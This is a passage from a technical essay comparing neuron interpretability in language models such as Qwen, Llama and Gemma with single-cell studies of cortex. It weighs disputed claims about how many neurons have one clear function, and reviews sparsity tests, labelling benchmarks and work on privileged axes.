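| Use | Good for several groups and one neuron in the capital circuit | Good: moving or removing outputs has the expected kind of effect |
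| Basis | Good for circuit size, against one set of learned features | Good for steering, but trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better |
| Completeness | Poor for one neuron, good for a set of 200 | Poor: most tested facts took dozens or hundreds of neurons |

A neuron's output label holds even when the neuron activates weakly, because its output vector never changes and a weaker activation adds less of the same vector. But small contributions from many neurons can add up. If 300 neurons each raise the score for "John" by 0.02, they raise it by 6 in total, nearly twice as much as the "John" neuron did in the example above. None of those 300 neurons would have "John" near the top of its list.

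## Neurons in Qwen models and the dispute of late 2026

Small contributions from many neurons can add up, so a researcher who labels neurons by their strongest activations has to show that the weaker activations matter little. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire tried to show this in Alibaba's Qwen models. Within weeks, critics repeated part of the work on other models and questioned the choice of text.

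### Nine poles in ten

A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, so Cammarata counts the positive and negative signs of its activation separately and calls each a *pole*. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. His earlier project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

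Counting poles gives a more favorable result than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those neurons can still have two jobs in total. Even a small percentage of unexplained poles is a large number. In Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with 884,736 poles, 3% would be about 26,500.

Cammarata is cautious about the 90%. The share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, on the neuron's depth in the network, and on what a reader accepts as one job, since similar idioms in two languages could be one job or two. He says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one. In the small samples he examined most closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is looser than having one main job, but closer to what interests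 him, the reason things share a neuron. He thinks most sharing comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one thing to related ones.

The tools can also report functions that a neuron doesn't have. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions because the program interpreted each activation using only the text before it. Often, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat".

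### How a threshold adds jobs

Invented counts for a similar neuron show how much the activation threshold matters. Suppose someone runs a million tokens through a model and sorts those that activate the neuron into topics. The neuron's highest activation is 10, and a topic counts as a job if it accounts for at least 10% of the activations above the threshold.

| Threshold | Activations above it | Titanic | Other voyages | Steam engines | Jobs |
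|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 300 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 2 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 27% | 44% | 29% | 3 |

This is a Titanic neuron at a threshold of 8, but at a threshold of 2 it has three jobs, of which the Titanic is the smallest. The number of jobs also depends on the choice of topics. A reader who groups the Titanic with other voyages under a single topic, "sea voyages", will find one job at a threshold of 5 and two at a threshold of 2.

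Cammarata also asks whether to set thresholds as percentiles or as fractions of the strongest activation. Even a high percentile can be a very lenient threshold for a neuron with a rare topic. Of a million tokens, only 1,100 activate this neuron above 2. A threshold at the 97th percentile would include 30,000 tokens, almost 29,000 of them with activations weaker than any in the table. A threshold at half of the neuron's maximum would be 5.

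The example is a problem for the claim that most poles have one job, but less so for the claim that a neuron's jobs are related, since voyages and steam engines are both clearly linked to the Titanic. Cammarata says that including weak activations in real neurons mostly adds related things and seldom makes the neuron harder to understand. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, much as CLIP's Trump neuron responded to Mike Pence.

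### Silencing the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary, or *dense*, model has one large MLP in each layer, but this model has many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to run for each token. According to inneratom-ai, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

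Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss was 2.00 before, it is now 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small increase in loss for removing more than nine activations in ten. But an average can hide severe damage to a few tokens, as it did for single classes in the image networks. If all the extra loss in this example came from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 1/330 of its previous probability.

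The experiment also doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary. The 320 strongest neurons differ from token to token, so a neuron that can be silenced on one token may be needed on the next.

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence on the rest of the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Stronger activations were also easier to describe precisely. These findings are good evidence for concentrating on strong activations, but they don't show that one label fits every activation above the 97th percentile. In the invented example, the "Titanic" label failed far above that point.

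The result does suggest that the neurons' own axes are special. If someone rotated the 4,096 activations at random, the new values would roughly follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8% would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation. Keeping just those values would discard most of the signal.

### Sorting activations by circuit

A neuron can have the same effect in texts that look unrelated, as it did for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Tigges and colleagues therefore group a neuron's activations by what the neuron computes. They trace its *subcircuits*, the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output, and cluster similar ones into *modes*.

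Their paper describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. Invented numbers for a similar neuron show how clustering can separate the two. Each number below is the strength of the neuron's connection to one earlier or later neuron on a particular text:

| Text | Earlier neuron for western states | Earlier neuron for storms | Later neuron for place names | Later neuron for weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
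| Skiing in Aspen | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| History of Denver | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Tornado in Oklahoma | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

One way to compare the rows is by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.98 for Aspen and Denver, but below 0.2 for the tornado and either of those. A clustering program would therefore put Aspen and Denver in one mode and the tornado in another.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had only one mode, or had one that affected the model's behaviour far more than the others. When a neuron had several important modes, there were few enough to describe. They acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

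Grouping activations by circuit depends less on a reader's judgement of whether two texts are similar, but researchers still have to decide how different two subcircuits must be to count as separate modes. The "John" neuron would have one mode if they compared only the later neurons, but it might have two if they also compared the earlier ones, because the model probably uses different neurons to recognise password cracking and the Gospels. A clustering program can also find groups where none exist, which is why the survey of mouse cortex compared its clusters with artificial data.

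Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline, which, as with the image networks, is an easier comparison for neurons than learned directions would be. In Llama, circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, but not smaller.

Judging modes by their overall importance could also hide some that matter. If a neuron responds to Colorado 999 times out of 1,000 and to instructions for making a weapon once, it has one dominant mode, but someone auditing the model for safety would still want to know about the weapon instructions.

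### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. The researchers then tested what another model could do with each description.

In the detection test, the model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that activated the neuron were mixed with random text. This contrast is easy because random text rarely mentions anything close to the neuron's topic. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description says "US states". If 50 passages mention Colorado and only one of 50 random passages mentions another state, the wrong description leads to the right prediction for 99 of the 100 passages. If the other 50 passages all mention Utah or Kansas, it leads to the right prediction for only 50.

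A judge can also be accurate even though most of the passages it picks don't activate the neuron. If a neuron fires in only one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't, fewer than 2% of the judge's picks will activate the neuron. Repeating the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would be a further check, because Heap and colleagues found that automated explanations often score about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

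The simulation test measures how much of a neuron's effect the description captures. The researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations that the judge model had predicted token by token from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. At that rate, if silencing a neuron adds 10 units of loss and at most 8 can be removed, the simulation removes 5.8, or 58% of the total.

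This is a better measure than the correlation that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, because it weights each mistake by how much it harms the model's predictions. A description that misses an important job will score badly even if the neuron rarely does that job. But the 73% covers only strong activations, so we can't infer from it whether the descriptions also fit weak ones.

The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to. It doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, because if a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a description that mentions only Colorado can be enough for a model to write text that activates it strongly.

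### The same test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity results all come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss, and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was much higher:

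| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person reading one label per second would take 79 hours to get through the labels of all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token.

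Part of the increase may come from the way inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models usually have lower losses, so 2.9% is a smaller absolute rise for them. For example, the limit allows a rise of 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2.0. The large model must therefore keep more neurons. This is unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase, though.

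The title of inneratom-ai's post, "LLMs are not already clean", is a stronger claim than these counts support. A model could need 286,000 neurons on each token, and each of them could still have a clear function. The post itself limits its conclusion to sparsity.

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left its *shared expert*, which processes every token, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. These figures fit a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,608. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. Goodfire's model is therefore less sparse than the 7.8% suggests, but it still needs a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models.

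### Does the router make neurons look selective?

Neurons in the experts of mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective because their strongest activations come from only a few different tokens, but inneratom-ai found that this is true only on the tokens that the router sends to those experts. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means clustering, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from measuring each neuron on a narrow set of similar tokens.

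For example, suppose a neuron would respond to both the programming language Python and the snake, but the router sends its expert only computer code. The neuron never receives text about snakes, so in the finished model it responds strongly only to programming. We couldn't expect neurons in a dense model to be as selective, because each of them processes every token.

It is unclear how far this applies to Goodfire's results, because the choice of expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model. Routing can't explain Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model. He reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, and that the results hold in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

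### Which texts should the labels cover?

The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. This concern has precedent, since one BERT neuron seemed to have a different meaning in each collection of text. The critic thinks labels should help us predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than reading the prompt would.

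testingthewaters proposes testing them on several kinds of unusual text, including nonsense, tokens that cause strange behaviour, and system prompts, which contain a model's standing instructions. Nonsense is the least important of these, because a label can be useful without covering it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, matter more. A label that works on news articles but fails on jailbreaks would be unreliable exactly when a safety team needed it.

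The hardest test on the list uses patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as the rules of a newly invented game in which it must choose the next move. No neuron can already be dedicated to those rules, because the game did not exist when the model was trained. The model must combine neurons that have other functions, or rely on attention. Every neuron's label could therefore be correct without any label mentioning the rules, and testing the labels on more ordinary text would not solve this problem.

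### From readable neurons to complex behaviour

Other critics doubt that readable neurons will explain what a model does. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. He also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

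Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both can be true. Someone can know what nearly every neuron does without knowing how those neurons work together. In Llama, researchers needed tens of thousands of connections among 1,000 neurons to account for most of the model's ability to make a verb agree with its subject. If 90% of neurons have one clear function, about 100 of those 1,000 will lack one.

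The same article reports that Chris Potts thinks the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier. Shone and Dunlap's audits are some evidence against this, because neuron readings helped an auditor find behaviours that extra training had hidden in a model. But the auditor could compare each neuron before and after the extra training. Someone trying to explain a behaviour that developed gradually during the original training has no such simple comparison.

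*Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when it was pushed along the output vector of a single neuron. The collection covers both directions for each of the model's 442,368 neurons. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. When pushed in the positive direction along the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7, it said it was a smallpox virus.

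These results are weak evidence of what the neurons normally do, because the added vectors were so large. The experiments first added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream, and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. If that vector is at right angles to the original state, the new state has a cosine of 0.78 with the neuron's vector and 0.62 with the original state. A random vector of the same length might also change the model's identity. The experiments used only one question, and a language model classified the replies without any human checks.

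The Goodfire results look better when researchers consider only strong activations:

| Test | Strong activations | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Good against random text, unknown for jailbreaks and newly invented patterns | Fair: more topics appear, but Cammarata finds most of them related |
| Range | Fair: descriptions fit best at the extremes | Poor for a label based on the strongest activations |
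| Use | Good: simulated activations repair much of the damage from silencing a neuron | Mixed: removing weak activations does little harm on average |
| Basis | Good for sparsity, but learned directions are a harder comparison | Unknown |
| Completeness | Poor: large models need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token | Poor |

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90%. To make the result comparable with his, the researchers would have to use the same threshold and the same rule for what counts as one job. It would also help to have raters who don't know whether they are looking at a neuron, a learned feature or a random direction, and to include passages on closely related topics that do not activate the neuron.

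## What the cases have in common and where cortex and networks differ

The nine cases differ in what researchers could measure as well as in the units themselves. This table rates the usual labels for the units on the five tests:

| Case | Breadth | Range | Use | Basis | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and face cells | Good for the stimuli tested | Poor for edges, good for faces | Untested for single cells | Good for edges, fair for faces | Poor |
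| Concept cells | Good across pictures and contexts | Fair: stray spikes are common | Untested | Some evidence | Poor |
| Prefrontal cells | Poor | Poor | Poor, on indirect evidence | Poor in most areas | Poor |
| Cells during speech | Fair in cortex, poor in hippocampus | Poor | Untested | Weak evidence | Poor |
| Cat-and-car and Spider-Man neurons | Mixed | Mostly unknown | Good for similar units | Fair, against random directions | Poor or unknown |
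| Toy neurons with rare features | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Early language-model neurons | Poor, except for sentiment | Poor, except for sentiment | Poor, except for sentiment | Mostly poor | Poor or unknown |
| Llama 3.1 neurons | Fair for inputs, good for outputs | Untested for inputs, good for outputs | Good for groups | Good for circuit size | Poor |
| Qwen neurons, strong activations | Good against random text | Fair | Good | Good, against random directions | Poor |

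No case clearly passes the test of completeness. This result carries over most reliably from cortex to networks, but it is also the least surprising, since duplicates are useful in almost any system. The brain studies lack the most important evidence for the test of use, because none of them silenced a single labelled cell. Cortex therefore gives us almost no basis for predicting whether a well-labelled unit does what its label implies.

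The ratings vary as much among brains as between brains and networks, and they also depend on method. The early and late language-model rows both include MLP neurons, and part of the improvement between them comes from better explainer models and from counting only strong activations.

Units with clear labels tend to respond to features that are common and useful for the task, such as edges in photographs or sentiment in product reviews. A unit's position predicts less reliably whether it will have a clear label. Tye and colleagues describe pure selectivity as an exception in cortex, found mostly where sensory signals enter and motor signals leave. Language models fit this pattern only near the output, where neurons often promote particular words. In the Pythia models, many early neurons each responded to unrelated phrases, and neurons in the middle layers were easier to interpret.

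### Three reasons for responding to several things

A unit may respond to several things because it computes a conjunction, because several features share it in superposition, or because it covers one broad or branching category. All three can produce the same list of top examples, but silencing the unit should have different effects in each case.

In the monkey's button task, a readout with weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the cells for $a$, $b$ and their conjunction $ab$ signals when to press. Without the $ab$ cell, the readout is correct for three of the four combinations but wrongly signals a press for the square under the second rule. A readout that only has to detect the square still makes no errors, because it can use the cell for $a$.

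Suppose four units represent six features in superposition, with each feature activating a different pair of units. Whales activate units 1 and 2, lorries 1 and 3, and violins 1 and 4. A later unit detects whales by responding when the activations of units 1 and 2 add up to more than 1.5. Silencing unit 1 makes the network miss whales, lorries and violins, but not the other three features. Switching on unit 1 alone triggers none of the detectors, because each responds only when both units in its pair are active.

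A vehicle unit, for example, responds to a broad category that includes cars, vans and lorries, and a later unit uses its output to predict wheels. Silencing the vehicle unit causes the same mistake for all three, and activating only that unit makes the network predict wheels.

| Reason | Silence the unit | Switch it on alone | How later units read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Errors only where the combination matters | The network acts as if the combination were present | Together with units for the separate variables |
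| Superposition | Errors on several unrelated features | Little effect | With a different partner for each feature |
| Broad category | The same kind of error for every member | The shared consequence appears | In the same way for every member |

The "John" neuron in Llama looks like a branching category on this test, because it promotes the same word in questions about password cracking and about the Gospels. The "social security" neurons in Pythia look like superposition, but nobody has found the later unit that should combine their outputs. For prefrontal cells, the only evidence is that the nonlinear part of the response shrinks when monkeys make mistakes.

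The two fields may also use different words for the same thing. Tye and colleagues give the example of a cell that responds to both written and spoken praise. They call this linear mixed selectivity and regard it as a product of abstraction. An interpretability researcher would probably call the cell a monosemantic praise neuron.

Some units seem to respond to several things only because the experimenter left out a variable. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit encoded the position of one object, but when the researchers analysed only two of the objects, units for the third appeared to encode a mixture of those two. Suppose a cell fires 10 spikes when an orange is near and none otherwise. If the orange is near on 80% of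 the trials with an apple nearby and 20% of the trials without one, someone who doesn't know about the orange will record an average of 8 spikes with the apple and 2 without it.

### When features should line up with units

Whether features end up on single units depends partly on how much energy activity uses. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) start from the facts that nerve cells cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. They measure energy as the mean squared activity, summed over the units.

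Suppose two features, $x$ and $y$, vary independently and take every value between 0 and 1 equally often. If each has its own unit, the mean squares of the two units' activity add up to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one unit carry $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. The second can fall to $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so it needs an added constant of $1/\sqrt{2}$ to stay non-negative. Each unit then has a mean square of 7/12, and the total rises to 7/6.

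The whole increase comes from the added constant. A unit's mean square is its variance plus its squared average. Rotation leaves the total variance at 1/6, but the squared averages add up to 1/2 when each feature has its own unit and to 1 after the rotation and shift. If activity could be negative, the rotated code would need no constant, and its mean squares would also add up to 2/3.

For any number of independent features, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and a range that extends a distance $a$ either side of its mean, the lowest cost of a linear code is

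$$\Big(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k \neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

where $M_{jk}$ is the weight of feature $k$ on unit $j$, and $C$ is the total variance of the units. The first term is the same for every code with that variance. The second is zero only if no unit depends on two features. In the example, it is 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, which is the difference between 7/6 and 2/3.

The proof applies only to linear codes, in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected a second theorem that left out this condition, and their correction includes a counterexample. The counterexample measures each rotated feature from its mean and assigns the positive and negative parts to separate units. In the example above, four such units have an energy of 1/6 at any angle, compared with 1/3 for the lowest-energy linear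 code whose outgoing weights have the same total size. Minimizing energy therefore does not favor aligning these units with the features' own axes, and a ReLU neuron can easily compute either the positive or the negative part.

For nonlinear networks, the theory rests on simulations. The networks learned separate units for separate features when they had ReLU units and penalties on both activity and weights, but the units stayed mixed if any one of these constraints was missing. Only the later layers separated the features when the inputs were a nonlinear function of them.

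Dorrell and colleagues then showed that the features need not be independent. The more important condition is that they can take their extreme values in every combination. Suppose $x$ and $y$ never come close to their extremes together, so that their distances from their means never add up to more than 0.6. Each rotated unit now needs an average of only $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, and the squared averages add up to 0.36. Separate units still need averages of 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, so the mixed code now has the lower total.

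The same thing happened in several nonlinear networks, where removing the extreme combinations from the training data mixed the units much more than removing middling ones or adding correlations did. Dorrell and colleagues also use the rule to explain two experiments on grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as a rat moves. In one experiment, rewards stayed in the same places all day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, sessions with fixed rewards alternated with sessions where rewards could be anywhere, and the cells kept a purely spatial pattern. A network trained on similar tasks kept place and reward in separate units until rewards were fixed in every room.

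Interpretability researchers can test this account's prediction by searching a model's training data for combinations that never occur. But the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, so one extremely rare example can change the best code. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, very improbable combinations no longer affected the networks' codes. Both theories also assume at least as many units as features, while the toy model of Elhage and colleagues has fewer units than features. A language model could therefore meet the other conditions for aligning features with neurons but have too few neurons to do so.

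Energy is one possible cause of alignment, and the choice of activation function is another, since it can determine which directions a network uses. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports networks with new activation functions that single out unusual axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes instead of the ordinary ones.

### Rotating the axes of brains and networks

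Most comparisons of brains with networks cannot detect this kind of alignment, because rotating the axes does not change their results. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) proposed a measure that matches individual units instead. Khosla and other colleagues then tested whether rotation worsens the match between two systems. They used one set of stimuli to pair each unit in one system with the most similar unit in the other, and measured how well the pairs agreed on new stimuli. They then rotated one system's axes and repeated the matching.

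*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes across individual brains, across networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. However, an axis in such work can be a voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan whose signal pools the activity of many cells. Matching voxels therefore show that brain areas specialise in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence about single cells.

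The effect is much weaker for language. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the residual streams of 12 language models. They compared the models with each other, with brain scans of people reading the same 627 sentences, and with linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical. These are the average correlations for the first two comparisons:

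| Matched with | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better for all 12 models in both brain experiments, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.07 means that one number in the residual stream accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in its matching voxel. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find also scored higher than the original axes in every comparison, and by a large margin in the comparisons with other models and with linguistic features. They report that the original axes in sensory cortex and image networks come much closer to the best possible score.

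In 2023, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues used an automated measure of visual interpretability, rather than random choice, to search for combinations of units that were easier to interpret than single units. They did this in both image networks and brain recordings. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *From superposition to sparse codes* that the combinations were easier to interpret on average in both.

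This is compatible with Khosla and colleagues' result, because single units can be better than random directions and worse than the best ones. De Varda and colleagues found this order in language models. Klindt's group took its result as evidence that brains may use superposition, but combinations of units would also be more interpretable than single units if the features were simply rotated away from the units. A further problem with the brain recordings is that a few hundred recorded cells will usually be fewer than the features in the pictures, even if the brain itself has enough cells for all of them.

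### Differences that weaken the prediction

Sampling can also make a feature look distributed when it has dedicated cells. Suppose a brain area has ten million cells, 1,000 of them dedicated to one feature. An experimenter who records 500 cells at random has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 1,000. If the sample misses them but the feature is weakly decodable from other cells, the feature will look distributed. In a network with the same code, a researcher can check every unit.

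Noise gives brains a reason to have duplicates. Ordinary networks lack this reason, because a language model computes essentially the same activations each time it reads the same text. Poor completeness may therefore have different causes in the two systems, and if so, we can infer little about the number of duplicates in a network from the number in cortex.

The energy argument also applies poorly to neural networks. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, roughly correspond to non-negative firing and limits on the energy connections use. Penalties on activity are less common in machine learning. The neurons in Llama and Qwen are also gated, so their activations can be negative. Without the non-negativity constraint, a rotated code uses no more energy than an aligned one, so if features line up with these neurons, something other than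 energy must be responsible.

Cortical cells can still signal in two directions by firing above or below a baseline. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells in V4, a visual area between V1 and the face patches. Their firing rates follow an axis from the least to the most effective image, and like the gated neurons, these cells need a label for each end. Unlike a gated neuron, which can rest near zero, a cell uses energy to maintain its baseline.

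Feedback makes it harder to give a cell one fixed label. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, used an illusion in which watching steady motion makes a still object seem displaced. Position signals in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex shifted in the same direction as people's reports. Standard image and video networks, including recurrent ones, showed no such shift. Tugsbayar and Richards (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, found that adding feedback made otherwise identical networks behave differently when they combined sight and sound. A neuron in a transformer computes its activation once per token, though attention lets earlier tokens influence it.

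The residual stream has no built-in privileged basis, so its numbers have no close counterpart among cells. But de Varda and colleagues' results show that its axes are not completely arbitrary. In models with random weights, the original axes had almost no advantage over rotated ones, but the advantage grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The advantage is too weak to justify treating a number in the residual stream like a cell in V1.

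### Should the same task produce the same units?

The best argument for using cortex to predict what networks will learn is based on the tasks they share. Yamins and Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that a hard task has few good solutions, so systems that solve it efficiently will resemble each other. In layers with a privileged basis, the resemblance should extend to single units. This would explain why edge detectors appear both in V1 and in the early layers of networks trained only to classify photographs.

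An experiment on image networks supports part of this. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks to sort small photographs while pushing the units in one layer towards or away from those of a reference network. In every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. Pushing a network away from any successful solution may make learning harder, so the comparison doesn't show that the reference network's units were the best available. A third group with no push would help to separate any benefit of pushing towards the reference from any harm of pushing away.

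*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) reports that dimensions shared by many of 162 vision models were easier to interpret than those specific to one model. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. But these dimensions come from the similarities between each model's representations of different objects, so a shared dimension need not correspond to a single unit in any model.

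The best argument against prediction is that this evidence is strongest for vision, while the current dispute is about language models. A shared task can explain shared units only for the work that brains and models have in common. People and language models both process text, but a brain must also move a body and remember where it has been, and a model must also predict code in dozens of programming languages.

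The shared part may be small. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) found that 1–3% of the dimensions in a language model's representations predicted brain activity as well as all of them did. For a model with 768 numbers per token, that is 8 to 23 dimensions. These were not the dimensions along which the model's representations varied most. A good overall match can therefore coexist with large differences. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise warns that two systems can look highly similar when they share only some of their features.

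Brain activity also predicts networks less well than networks predict brain activity. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that changing how a network's representations are arranged can reduce this asymmetry. Some asymmetry is expected because experimenters record so few cells, but the asymmetry means that a model's success in predicting a cell is poor evidence that the model's other units have counterparts in the brain.

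None of these studies compared single human cells with the MLP neurons of a language model, which is the comparison needed to address the dispute. Researchers could run the rotation test on single-cell recordings from patients who listened to stories and on a model that read the same stories. If rotating the MLP neurons did not change how well they matched the cells, the recordings would not support reading those neurons one at a time, even if the model predicted the patients' overall brain activity well.
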